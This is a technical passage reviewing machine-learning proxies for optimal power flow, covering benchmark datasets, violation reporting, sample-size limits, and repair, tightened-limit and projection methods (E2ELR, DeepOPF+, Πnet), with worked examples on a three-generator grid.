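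PGLearn, their own collection, adds a factor that all loads share:

$$\tilde{d}_i = b \, \epsilon_i \, d_i$$

The shared factor $b$ is drawn for each sample from a range 40 percentage points wide, such as 70 to 110 per cent. Klamkin and colleagues set the top of the range by scaling up the snapshot in steps of 10 per cent until the problem became infeasible. The factors $\epsilon_i$ vary between 0.8 and 1.2 for each load, separately for active and reactive power. The collection holds more than 10 million samples on grids of up to 23,643 buses, with solutions for AC-OPF, DC-OPF and an intermediate convex relaxation. It also includes a year of synthetic time series for two of the grids. A separate set holds the inputs for which the solver failed on at least one of the three problems. A reviewer can use it to see how a proxy behaves when there may be no feasible answer. The accompanying software,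 ML4OPF, computes the constraints and includes ready-made penalty and Lagrangian methods.

An operator with a forecast can deliberately sample a narrower range of cases. Chen simulated a market in which training for the next day starts at noon. For each of four days, 2,000 scenarios of demand, wind and sun gave 576,000 dispatches, one for every five minutes of each scenario. Chen assigned whole scenarios to training or testing. Dispatches five minutes apart are nearly identical, so splitting them at random would have put near-copies of the training cases into the test set.

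A network's test results should also be compared with those of a simple method. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (Dada and Lawrence, 2025) compared a well-known neural network, DeepOPF-V, with a rule that ignores demand and always returns each bus's average voltage from the training data. The rule predicted voltages about as well as the network, so a low prediction error may show only that the answers in the dataset hardly vary. On a 30-bus dataset designed to include many combinations of binding limits, linear regression beat both DeepOPF-V and a newer transformer network.

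### How wide the network has to be

A network's size affects whether anyone can later prove properties of it, because the computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the number of ReLU units. Published AC-OPF proxies for the same 118-bus grid have between 50 and 1,024 units per layer. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, looked for the smallest width that suffices. They started with a very small two-hidden-layer network and trained it on solved examples until its validation error stopped falling. If it performed better than the previous size, they added 10 units to each hidden layer and trained again; otherwise, they stopped.

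With 20,000 training examples on the 118-bus grid, the procedure ended at 50 units per layer. The comparison networks, from the ML4OPF library, have 472 units per layer and about 16 times as many parameters. Errors and violations in the table are in per unit.

| Training loss | Units per layer | Optimality gap (%) | Mean equality error | Largest equality error | Largest inequality violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
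| Squared error, grown in steps | 50 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.214 | 0.180 |
| Squared error | 472 | 0.55 | 0.215 | 1.796 | 1.603 |
| Absolute error | 472 | 1.14 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.006 |
| Squared error with penalty | 472 | 1.91 | 0.158 | 1.103 | 0.690 |
| Absolute error with penalty | 472 | 3.84 | 0.151 | 0.827 | 0.899 |

The narrow network has the smallest optimality gap and the smallest mean equality error. However, the wide network trained on absolute error has a smaller largest equality error, and its largest inequality violation is 30 times smaller. Which network is better therefore depends on whether averages or worst cases matter more. Adding a penalty to the squared error reduced the violations but more than tripled the optimality gap, while adding one to the absolute error increased both.

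None of the five networks is close to feasible. On a base of 100 MW, a mean equality error of 0.049 is nearly 5 MW, about 500 times a tolerance of 0.01 MW. Khandelwal and colleagues also tried clipping, which moves any output outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. Clipping eliminated the inequality violations they measured, but it reduced the mean equality error only to 0.040.

The study gives good evidence that this grid needs fewer than 472 units. It gives weaker evidence that narrowing a network improves its accuracy, because the narrow network was also trained differently. However, Liu and colleagues also found that a four-layer AC-OPF network with 512 units per layer was less accurate than one with 128, despite using nearly five times the computation. In a later proof, the search might finish with 100 hidden units but not with 944.

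### Reporting violations

A mean error does not show how large the worst error is. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) reports how far a graph neural network, whose structure follows the layout of the grid, exceeded generators' reactive power limits. The median was 0.033 per unit, the 95th percentile 0.138 and the maximum 0.418. On a base of 100 MW these are about 3, 14 and 42 Mvar, so the worst case was more than 12 times the median. Averaging over equipment also hides errors. In Chen's tests for a day in August, the mean error was 0.19 MW over all generators but 2.2 MW over those above 100 MW.

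Totals have a different weakness, because positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a proxy for AC-OPF returns voltages and generator outputs that leave 30 MW too much at one bus and 30 MW too little at another. The system-wide imbalance is zero, but 30 MW would have to travel between the two buses over lines that may already be full. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) avoids this by taking the largest mismatch at any bus, in MW and Mvar, for each of about 500 scenarios on each of two grids. But it then reports the median over the scenarios, so half of them could be far worse than the published figure. To know the worst case, a reader needs the maximum over all buses and all samples, together with the input that produced it.

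Klamkin and colleagues recommend reporting four numbers for each type of constraint: the mean violation, the maximum, the share of constraints violated and the total. They also suggest measuring the distance to the nearest feasible answer, because removing a small violation can require a large change to the answer. For example, if moving a megawatt of output from one generator to another changes the flow on an overloaded line by only 0.02 MW, removing an overload of 1 MW means moving 50 MW.

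Finding no violations of a limit is informative only if some of the test cases could have broken it. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports no line overloads on grids of 14 and 57 buses for any of the neural networks tested, and suggests that the lines in these grids are not congested. A test report should therefore include how often each type of limit was binding in the solver's answers. Answers can also violate limits even when the optimality gap is tiny. On the 300-bus DC-OPF problem, Liu and colleagues measured an average gap of −0.003 per cent for plain linear regression, but its answers still violated network limits.

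### What 5,000 clean samples establish

Suppose a proxy passes a test on 5,000 independent samples without a single violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{5000}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{5000} = 0.06\%$$

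A system dispatched every five minutes has 105,120 dispatches a year, so a violation rate of 0.06 per cent means about 63 violations a year. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 314 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 63 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 21 |
| 315,000 | 0.00095% | 1 |

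Test sets are often small because developers take them from their solved examples, and solving is slow. But checking whether a dispatch is feasible doesn't require the optimal answer. For DC-OPF, the check takes a sum and a matrix multiplication. Chen's plain networks compute 256 dispatches for the 30,000-bus grid in roughly 10 milliseconds, so 315,000 would take about 12 seconds. Developers could therefore test feasibility on far more inputs than they have time to solve, at least for linear problems where they know a feasible answer exists.

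The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. Five thousand consecutive dispatches cover only about 17 days and contain much less information than 5,000 independent draws. The developer must also have chosen the network before the test. A network with a true violation rate of 0.06 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of showing no violations, so a developer who tests 20 such networks can expect one of them to pass by luck.

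The inputs in operation must also follow the same distribution as the test inputs, which is the hardest condition to meet. Total demand hardly varies in test data with independent load factors, so a test on such data gives no limit on the proxy's violation rate during a cold evening. Even if the distributions match, violations in operation are likely to cluster, because demand changes slowly. Sixty-three violations could be a single stretch of five and a quarter hours, probably when the grid is under stress. The limit also applies only to how often violations occur, so a violation of 0.02 MW counts the same as one of 500 MW.

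A sampled test can also miss a small region where the proxy always fails. Suppose a proxy for the three-generator grid gives a wrong dispatch only for demands between 150 and 150.05 MW. This is 0.05 per cent of the input region from 100 to 200 MW, and a test with 5,000 random demands has an 8 per cent chance of missing it. With hundreds of separate loads, a failure region can span a wide range of each load's demand and still take up far less than 0.05 per cent of the input region. Random samples would almost never hit it, so finding it requires a systematic search of the input region.

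## Repairing dispatch answers by formula and training with tightened limits

Because a sampled test can miss failures, some researchers design proxies that cannot break certain limits. One method adds a repair layer, a formula that changes the network's answer so that chosen constraints hold. Another trains the network to keep its answers a set distance inside the limits, so that its errors do not push them past the true limits.

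### The repair, step by step

Chen and colleagues call their method end-to-end learning and repair (E2ELR). It solves the version of economic dispatch in which only the line limits are soft. An ordinary ReLU network with three to five layers takes the demand at every bus and returns one number $a_i$ for each generator. The first step squashes this number into the generator's range with a sigmoid, a function whose value always lies between 0 and 1:

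$$p_i = \bar{p}_i \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i}}$$

Each generator is now within its own limits, but the total usually misses the demand $D$. The second step corrects the total by proportional response. If there is too little power, every generator rises by the same fraction of its headroom, the distance to its maximum. If there is too much, every generator falls by the same fraction of the distance to its minimum. In the general form that Van Hentenryck gives, the repaired dispatch is

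$$\tilde{p} = p + \eta\,(\bar{p} - p), \quad \eta = \frac{D - \sum_i p_i}{\sum_i \bar{p}_i - \sum_i p_i} \qquad \text{if } \sum_i p_i < D$$

$$\tilde{p} = p - \eta\,(p - \underline{p}), \quad \eta = \frac{\sum_i p_i - D}{\sum_i p_i - \sum_i \underline{p}_i} \qquad \text{otherwise}$$

As long as $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, each generator ends up between its old output and one of its limits, so it cannot leave its range. The total changes by $\eta$ times the total headroom, which equals the missing amount. An answer that already meets demand gives $\eta = 0$ and does not change.

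The formula fails when demand is outside the range the generators can produce together. If demand is above total capacity, $\eta$ would exceed 1 and push generators past their maximum, so Chen and colleagues cap it at 1, which leaves every generator at full output. They apply the same cap if demand is below the sum of the minimum outputs.

The prediction (70, 65, 15) for the three-generator grid is 30 MW short of the 180 MW demand. The generators have 90 MW of headroom, so $\eta$ is one third.

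| Generator | Prediction (MW) | Headroom (MW) | Increase (MW) | Repaired output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 65 | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 30 | 180 |

The repaired dispatch meets demand and costs 3,700 dollars an hour, 1.4 per cent above the optimum of 3,650. But generators 1 and 2 now send 150 MW over a line that can carry 145. The prediction had put 135 MW on that line, so the repair caused the overload. The formula doesn't account for line limits or costs, and it assigned half of the added power to generators 1 and 2.

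The third step repairs the reserves. A generator's reserve cannot exceed its spare capacity or a fixed amount $\bar{r}_i$ that it could deliver quickly, so its largest possible reserve is $\min(\bar{r}_i, \bar{p}_i - p_i)$. If these amounts add up to less than the requirement, the method shifts output from generators with $p_i > \bar{p}_i - \bar{r}_i$ to the others. The first group gains a megawatt of reserve for each megawatt its output falls, and the second loses no reserve until its generators reach $\bar{p}_i - \bar{r}_i$. Within each group, the method again divides the shift in proportion to the room available.

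Suppose each of the three generators can hold up to 20 MW in reserve and the requirement is 53 MW. At outputs of (80, 70, 30) MW, the reserves are 20, 10 and 20 MW, which is 3 MW short. The repair moves 3 MW of output from generator 2 to generator 3, because raising generator 1's output would reduce its reserve. The result is (80, 67, 33), with 53 MW of reserve and the same total output.

If the shift stops before it covers the shortage, no dispatch could have covered it. The shift stops when the first group has no more output to transfer or the second group has no room to take more. In the first case, every generator already holds its full $\bar{r}_i$ in reserve, and in the second, all the spare capacity on the grid already counts as reserve. Total reserve cannot exceed either amount.

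The last step computes the line flows and adds a penalty of 1,500 dollars for each megawatt above a limit. Without a reserve requirement, the repaired dispatch (80, 70, 30) exceeds the line limit by 5 MW, so its total cost is 11,200 dollars, about three times the optimum. This dispatch is feasible for economic dispatch with soft line limits, but it fails the specification for the three-generator grid, where the line limit is hard.

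### Training through the repair

A developer could train a plain network and apply these formulas only when using it, but E2ELR includes them in training. Its self-supervised loss is the cost of the repaired dispatch plus the charge for overloads. The loss needs no penalty for power balance or reserves, because the repaired answer meets both whenever that is possible. The developer therefore has no penalty weight to tune, and training can focus on reducing cost.

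The formulas are simple arithmetic, so training can calculate how a change in the network's raw answer affects the final cost. In the example, suppose the network raises generator 3 from 15 to 16 MW. The repair then spreads 29 MW over 89 MW of headroom, and the line carries 149.66 MW instead of 150. The overload charge falls by about 506 dollars and the generation cost rises by 12. Training therefore moves the raw answer towards more output from generator 3, even though it is the most expensive generator.

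Chen and colleagues tested the method on six grids and compared it with several other methods. One of these, DC3, predicts the output of every generator but one, computes the last from the power balance, and then takes a fixed number of small steps to reduce any remaining violations. The table gives the average optimality gap in per cent, including the charge for power imbalance, for self-supervised networks on the problem without reserves.

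| Buses | Plain network | Plain network, repaired afterwards | DC3 | DC3, repaired afterwards | E2ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35.66 | 3.82 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.74 |
| 1,354 | 62.07 | 3.24 | 2.57 | 2.35 | 0.63 |
| 6,470 | 40.73 | 11.52 | 2.82 | 2.10 | 1.30 |
| 9,241 | 43.68 | 3.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 13,659 | 57.58 | 20.59 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 30,000 | 108.91 | 7.89 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

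Repairing a plain network's answers after training helps a great deal, but still leaves a gap 5 to 98 times that of E2ELR. Both methods use the same repair formula, so most of the difference probably comes from training the network through that formula. E2ELR's gap is largest on the French grid with 6,470 buses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the grid's heavier congestion. Adding reserve requirements hardly changes the results, with gaps from 0.19 to 1.68 per cent.

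A feasible answer can still be far from optimal. LOOP, another method in the comparison, satisfied every hard limit, but its gaps were between 32 and 53 per cent because its training got stuck in poor solutions. DC3 has small gaps but often fails to meet the power balance. On the grid with 13,659 buses, only 19 per cent of its answers met it, and a batch of 256 took 561 milliseconds, compared with 8 for E2ELR.

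The repair adds almost no computing time. On the 30,000-bus grid, the power balance formula takes 6 microseconds, while a solver takes 18 milliseconds to find the nearest dispatch that meets the same hard limits. When applied after training, the two repairs gave almost identical gaps. Training E2ELR took 45 minutes on that grid and no more than an hour on any grid. These training times exclude the search for the best network size, which covered six combinations of depth and width.

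Chen and colleagues average the gaps with a shifted geometric mean, which reduces the influence of large values and so gives a lower figure than an ordinary mean. With 99 gaps of 0.1 per cent and one of 100 per cent, the ordinary mean is 1.1 per cent and the shifted geometric mean is 0.15 per cent. Such outliers may well exist, since Klamkin and colleagues cite studies in which proxies with average gaps under 1 per cent had gaps above 100 per cent on their worst inputs. The tables also omit the size of the line overloads in megawatts.

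A guaranteed power balance makes a proxy more useful for risk studies. Van Hentenryck compared simulated days run with a solver and with different proxies. The solver and E2ELR, which guarantees the balance, both found no risk of a power imbalance, while proxies without the guarantee reported imbalances caused only by their own errors. E2ELR also accurately located the overloads on a congested line, whereas the other proxies raised many false alarms.

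### Training with tightened limits

Some operators also need hard line limits. *DeepOPF+* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this for DC-OPF without a repair layer. Its network predicts the output of every generator except the slack generator, which supplies the remaining power. The power balance therefore holds exactly, and squashing keeps the predicted outputs in range. Prediction errors can still push the slack generator or a line past its limit.

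Suppose no prediction is ever more than $\varepsilon$ away from the answer the network was trained to give. The slack generator absorbs the errors of all the others, so with $G$ generators its output is off by at most $(G-1)\,\varepsilon$. The flow on line $e$ is off by at most

$$k_e\,\varepsilon, \qquad k_e = \sum_j |S_{ej}|$$

where $S$ is the matrix of line-flow shares in the DC-OPF constraints. If the training examples come from a problem whose limits are tighter by these margins, the network's errors cannot carry its answers across the true limits.

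If generator 3 is the slack in the small example and the predictions for generators 1 and 2 are each off by at most 1 MW, both margins are 2 MW. The training problem therefore limits the line to 143 MW and keeps generator 3 between 2 and 58 MW. For a demand of 180 MW, the best dispatch under these limits is (100, 43, 37), which costs 60 dollars, or 1.6 per cent, more than the true optimum. If the network's prediction for generator 2 is 1 MW too high, the dispatch becomes (100, 44, 36), which is still within the original line limit.

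$\varepsilon$ is hard to find. Zhao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the worst error for the hardest possible problem, which shows that small networks need large margins. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the trained network's error, and they acknowledge that a tight one is hard to obtain. The margins would also be very large. On the 300-bus grid, the largest $k_e$ is 299, so an error of 1 MW would require a margin of up to 299 MW on a line. Part of that margin is unnecessary, because the sum includes buses without generators, which have no output to predict.

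The experiments therefore used margins chosen by trial and error and expressed as a percentage of each limit. Each load varied independently between 100 and 130 per cent of its normal value, and each test had 5,000 cases.

| Buses | Feasible without margin (%) | Feasible with 3.5% margin (%) | Feasible with 7% margin (%) | Extra cost with 7% margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94.02 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 |
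| 118 | 61.66 | 97.72 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 63.36 | 91.20 | 100 | 1.94 |
| 300 | 75.94 | 97.92 | 100 | 0.28 |

A margin of 7 per cent removed every violation in the tests. These figures are not guarantees, because nobody had shown that the networks' worst errors were smaller than the margins.

### How large the margin can be, and when the guarantee holds

The successor by Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, replaces trial and error with three calculations. The first finds the largest margin that still leaves a feasible answer for every input. If it were any larger, some inputs would have no training answer. With each constraint written as $g_j(p, d) \le e_j$, the largest margin is

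$$\Delta = \min_{d} \; \max_{p} \; \min_j \; \frac{e_j - g_j(p, d)}{|e_j|}$$

where $d$ ranges over the whole input region and $p$ over the dispatches that are feasible for $d$. For each demand, the inner part finds the dispatch that stays as far as possible from its nearest limit, measured as a fraction of that limit. The outer minimum then picks the demand that leaves the least room.

On the three-generator grid, with demands from 100 to 200 MW, the hardest demand is 200 MW. The line and generator 3 can together supply 205 MW, so both limits can shrink by at most 5/205, or 2.4 per cent. This lowers the line limit to 141.5 MW and generator 3's limit to 58.5 MW. If the range of demands extended to 205 MW, the most the grid can serve, $\Delta$ would be zero and the method could not start. The margin therefore depends on both the grid and the range of demands the operator chooses.

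This margin costs money even if the network makes no errors. At a demand of 180 MW, the tighter line limit moves 3.5 MW from generator 2 to generator 3 and raises the cost by 2.9 per cent. At 100 MW, the optimum leaves generator 3 off, but as the slack generator it needs a margin at its lower limit too. Running it at 1.5 MW to provide that margin raises the cost by 5.9 per cent.

The second calculation checks whether the network is large enough. It adjusts the weights to make the worst violation of the tightened limits anywhere in the region as small as possible. If that violation, $\rho$, is above $\Delta$, the network doubles in width and the calculation starts again. If $\rho$ is at most $\Delta$, the network can exceed the tightened limits but not the true ones. These weights already guarantee feasible answers, but they are chosen without regard to cost.

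The third calculation lowers the cost. It trains the network on solved examples with tightened limits, then searches the whole region for the input with the largest violation, $\gamma$. While $\gamma$ is above the margin, the method solves about 100 new examples within 1 per cent of that input, adds them to the training set, and repeats the training and search. In the experiments this took no more than 52 rounds.

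Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee under three conditions: $\Delta > 0$, $\rho \le \Delta$ and $\gamma \le \Delta$. The third matters most to someone reviewing a finished network, because it concerns the network that will run. The other two show that the training problem has answers and that a network of this size can satisfy the limits. The search for $\gamma$ relies on the on-off encoding of ReLU units and on proof methods for worst-case violations. If the constraints are linear and the solver stops early, it still provides an upper bound on $\gamma$, and the guarantee holds if that bound is at most $\Delta$. With curved constraints the solver may provide no valid bound, so the "convex constraints" in the title covers more cases than the method can generally handle.

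### What the worst-case search found

The table compares three networks for each grid. The first was trained only on random samples, with a margin of 7 per cent, and passed all 10,000 test cases. The second comes from the network-size calculation, and the third from repeated training on the worst inputs.

| Buses | Largest possible margin (%) | Worst violation, random samples only (%) | Extra cost, random samples only (%) | Extra cost, network-size calculation (%) | Extra cost, worst-input training (%) |
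|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.0 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 118 | 16.7 | 43.96 | 0.50 | 2.42 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 21.6 | 252.88 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

On the 300-bus grid, a network that had passed every test exceeded a limit by more than two and a half times the limit's value. The worst inputs always had every load at its minimum or maximum, a combination that random sampling almost never produces. After the networks were trained on these inputs, the search found no violations on any of the three grids, and the extra cost was slightly lower than before.

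A smaller margin can be enough. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues split the region into light and heavy demand and trained separate networks with margins of 3 and 7 per cent. All the networks satisfied the limits throughout their regions. On the 118-bus grid under heavy demand, the smaller margin reduced the extra cost from 0.41 to 0.19 per cent. However, a smaller margin leaves less room for error, so it may require a larger network or more training.

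The reported speed-ups of 86 to 228 times depend on comparison with a slow solver. Zhao and colleagues used Pypower, which took 84 milliseconds to solve the 300-bus problem. Chen and colleagues solved a similar problem of that size with Gurobi in 12 milliseconds. The formulations and computers differ, but the speed-up over a fast commercial solver would probably be closer to 20 times.

### Choosing between the two methods

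| | E2ELR | Tightened limits with worst-input training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits guaranteed | Generators, power balance, reserves | Generators, power balance, lines |
| Inputs covered | Any demand for which the hard limits can be met | The input region used in the search |
| Solved examples needed | None | 50,000, plus about 100 per round |
| Largest grid tested | 30,000 buses | 300 buses |
| Average extra cost | 0.19 to 1.68% | 0.03 to 0.43% |

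The costs in the last row are not directly comparable. Total demand varied widely in Chen and colleagues' tests but hardly at all in those of Zhao and colleagues, who varied each load independently. The two groups also used different cost functions and averages, and only the E2ELR figures include charges for overloaded lines.

The two methods differ more clearly in the work they need before deployment. E2ELR needs one training run for each network size tried. The other method has to calculate the margin, solve examples and search the whole region after every round of training. Zhao and colleagues report that calculating the margin and network size took less than 20 minutes, but Chen and colleagues cite a training time of more than a week for a closely related version on a 300-bus grid.

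Grids also change, often from hour to hour. When a generator shuts down, its maximum output becomes zero, and the E2ELR formula uses the new limit immediately. The network's answers remain feasible, though they may be expensive until someone retrains it. With tightened limits, the same change invalidates the guarantee, and the developer has to repeat the margin calculation and the search. Chen and colleagues also point out that a constraint cannot be tightened if its upper and lower limits coincide.

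E2ELR therefore suits risk studies on large grids, where a priced overload is useful information. The tightened limits suit a small grid with a fixed layout and line limits that must hold. Both methods guarantee limits only in a DC model, so their answers still need adjusting before dispatch. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the lowest possible cost of that adjustment. The optimality gaps of both methods do not include this cost.

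## Projecting answers onto convex limits

On the three-generator grid, the E2ELR repair formula restored the power balance but overloaded the line, because it corrects one limit without regard to the others. A projection layer corrects all the limits together. It replaces the network's raw answer $y_{\text{raw}}$ with the feasible answer closest to it:

$$\Pi_{C(x)}(y_{\text{raw}}) = \arg\min_{z \in C(x)} \lVert z - y_{\text{raw}} \rVert^2$$

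Orthogonal projection replaces the network's answer with the nearest point in the feasible set. There is exactly one such point if the set is convex, but there can be several if it is not. For example, a planned position at the centre of a round obstacle is equally close to every point on the obstacle's edge.

For a demand of 180 MW, the prediction (70, 65, 15) is 30 MW short. The smallest change that meets demand adds 10 MW to each generator, giving (80, 75, 25), but this puts 155 MW on a line limited to 145 MW. Once the line limit is included, generator 3 has to rise to 35 MW, and generators 1 and 2 share the remaining 10 MW equally. The projected answer is (75, 70, 35), which satisfies every limit in the specification.

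The projected dispatch costs 3,900 dollars an hour, 6.8 per cent more than the optimum, because projection minimises distance, not cost. The extra cost is much smaller when the prediction is more accurate. For example, projection changes the dispatch (100, 46, 34), which overloads the line by 1 MW, to (99.5, 45.5, 35), which costs 3,655 dollars an hour, 0.14 per cent above the optimum. Projection onto a convex set also never moves an answer further from any feasible point, including the optimum. If a raw answer for this grid lies within 1 MW of the optimum in straight-line distance, the projected answer does too, and costs at most 29 dollars an hour more than the optimum.

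### How Πnet computes the nearest point

When several limits interact, there is usually no formula for the nearest point, so a program has to search for it. Πnet, which Grontas and colleagues developed at ETH Zürich, splits the feasible set into two simpler sets that each have a formula. Suppose the limits are $Ey = q$ and $l \le Cy \le u$. Πnet adds an auxiliary variable $w$ that stands for $Cy$, and defines

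$$\mathcal{A} = \{(y, w) : Ey = q, \; Cy - w = 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{K} = \{(y, w) : l \le w \le u\}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is an intersection of hyperplanes, and projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. Projecting onto the box $\mathcal{K}$ means clipping each number to its range. Limits on single outputs, such as a generator's maximum, also go into the box. On the small grid, $w$ is the line flow $p_1 + p_2$. The power balance and the definition of $w$ define $\mathcal{A}$, while the generator limits and $w \le 145$ define $\mathcal{K}$.

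A point in both sets is feasible. To find the one nearest to the raw answer, Πnet uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which repeats three updates:

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{A}}(s_k)$$

$$t_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{K}}\left( \frac{2z^{y}_{k+1} - s^{y}_k + 2\sigma\, y_{\text{raw}}}{1 + 2\sigma}, \;\; 2z^{w}_{k+1} - s^{w}_k \right)$$

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \omega\,(t_{k+1} - z_{k+1})$$

The superscripts mark the parts of each vector that belong to $y$ and $w$. The point $z$ always lies on the hyperplane and $t$ always lies in the box, while $s$ carries the difference between them into the next round. The parameter $\sigma > 0$ sets how strongly each round pulls towards the raw answer, and $\omega$, between 0 and 2, sets the step size. When $z$ and $t$ coincide, the updates change nothing further, and $z$ is the projection.

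The table shows the first rounds for the prediction (70, 65, 15), with $\sigma = 0.5$, $\omega = 1$, and $s_0$ set to the raw answer and its line flow of 135 MW.

| Iteration | $z$: generators 1, 2 and 3 (MW) | Total (MW) | Line flow (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76, 71, 33 | 180 | 147 |
| 2 | 75.6, 70.6, 33.8 | 180 | 146.2 |
| 3 | 75.36, 70.36, 34.28 | 180 | 145.72 |
| Limit | 75, 70, 35 | 180 | 145 |

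Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining overload. After 12 rounds the overload is 0.007 MW, within the 0.01 MW tolerance.

### What a finite number of iterations guarantees

Πnet returns $z$ after a fixed number of iterations. Because $z$ lies on the hyperplane, it satisfies the equalities after every iteration, apart from rounding. It satisfies the inequalities only approximately, but the error shrinks towards zero as the iterations continue. For linear limits, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a fixed number of extra iterations, about nine in the example. For general convex limits, the known guarantee is weaker, and a hundredfold reduction can take a hundred times as many iterations.

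Grontas and colleagues choose the number of iterations by projecting random points for 150 inputs from the validation set and finding a number that brings the violations below a threshold. An unusual input may need more iterations. On the smaller of their test problems, extra iterations after training lowered the violations without changing the optimality gap, so an operator could check each answer and continue iterating until it meets the tolerance.

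All of this assumes that a feasible answer exists. At a demand of 210 MW, the small grid has none. The iteration would still return outputs that add up to 210 MW, but it could not reduce the other violations to zero.

### Training through the projection

To train the network, a developer needs to know how a small change in the raw answer alters the projected one. One way is to unroll the loop, which means differentiating every iteration in turn and keeping all of them in memory. Πnet instead uses the fact that the final $s^*$ is a fixed point. If $\Phi$ stands for one round of the three updates, then $s^* = \Phi(s^*, y_{\text{raw}})$, and the implicit function theorem gives

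$$\left( I - \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s} \right) \frac{\partial s^*}{\partial y_{\text{raw}}} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y_{\text{raw}}}$$

This is a linear system whose size does not depend on the number of earlier iterations. Πnet solves a transposed version approximately, by default in at most 25 steps, each of which takes about as much computation as one forward iteration.

Nguyen and Donti (2025) point out in *FSNet* that this kind of differentiation relies on the inner problem being solved. Πnet uses its last iterate in place of the true fixed point, so its gradients are approximate. Grontas and colleagues compared these gradients with numerical derivatives on two problems, and the error fell quickly as they added backward steps. However, they ran 200 forward iterations in that test and only 50 when training on the same kind of problem, so the gradients in training may be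 less accurate.

Even an exact gradient loses information. Near the prediction (70, 65, 15), small changes to the raw output of generator 3 leave its projected output at 35 MW. Only the difference between the raw outputs of generators 1 and 2 affects the result. Raising the raw output of generator 1 by 1 MW raises its projected output by 0.5 MW, lowers that of generator 2 by the same amount, and saves 5 dollars an hour. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes the general rule that projection preserves gradient components along the constraint surface and suppresses those perpendicular to it. It presents this as an advantage, since training follows only directions compatible with the limits. In the example, training could end at the raw answer (95, 40, 15), which is still 30 MW short but projects onto the optimum.

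The gradient can be zero at a corner of the feasible set. The raw answer (30, 75, 55) projects onto (40, 80, 60), the most expensive corner for the small grid at 5,000 dollars an hour. Small changes to the three raw outputs do not change the projected answer, so training on this sample does not move the network towards a cheaper dispatch.

Projecting only after training avoids this problem, but without a penalty for violations, a network that minimises cost within the generator limits learns to return (0, 0, 0). This answer projects to (60, 60, 60), which costs 4,800 dollars an hour, 32 per cent above the optimum.

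Experiments have given conflicting results on which approach works better. On a non-convex problem with 100 variables, Grontas and colleagues trained two networks for about 8 seconds each. The average gap was 0.22 per cent for the network trained with projection and 2.2 per cent for the one trained with a penalty, whose answers were projected only after training. Longer training reduced the first gap to 0.07 per cent but did not improve the second.

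Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, found the opposite on two trajectory problems. The table gives the average objective value as a multiple of the optimum.

| Training method | Problem with linear limits | Problem with linear and quadratic limits |
|---|---|---|
| Projection during training, no penalty | 11.81 | 2.34 |
| Projection afterwards, no penalty in training | 1.05 | 7.98 |
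| Projection afterwards, penalty in training | 1.02 to 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.15 |

Vanishing gradients could explain the first row, although Tordesillas and colleagues did not test for them. A loss that combines projection with a penalty might do better than either alone. Nguyen and Donti use a similar loss, which adds the squared distance between the raw and corrected answers to the objective, but their correction step reduces the violations by gradient descent instead of finding the nearest point. The added term gives the network a training signal even at a corner, though that signal points towards the nearest feasible answer and not towards one with a better objective value.

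### The Πnet benchmark

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on a standard family of problems with random constraint matrices. The larger version has 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. Only the right-hand sides of the equalities change from one problem to the next, much as demand changes on a fixed grid. The objective is either a convex quadratic function or a non-convex function with sine terms. An answer counts as a success if it violates no constraint by more than 0.001 and its optimality gap is at most 5 per cent.

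| Problem | Solver, one problem | Πnet, one problem | Solver, 1,024 problems | Πnet, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, 100 variables | 1.9 ms | 5.5 ms | 1.9 s | 0.013 s |
| Convex, 1,000 variables | 666 ms | 6.3 ms | 681 s | 0.28 s |
| Non-convex, 100 variables | 33 ms | 5.6 ms | 42 s | 0.013 s |
| Non-convex, 1,000 variables | 10.2 s | 6.3 ms | 10,720 s | 0.28 s |

The solver can reuse calculations from earlier problems with the same structure. This cuts its time on a single small convex problem to 0.6 milliseconds, which extends its lead there. On a large convex problem, reuse cuts its time from 666 to 60 milliseconds, so Πnet is about ten times faster instead of a hundred. The solver takes roughly 1,024 times as long on a batch as on a single problem, which suggests that it solved the problems one after another. Running it on many processor cores would narrow the gap on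 batches.

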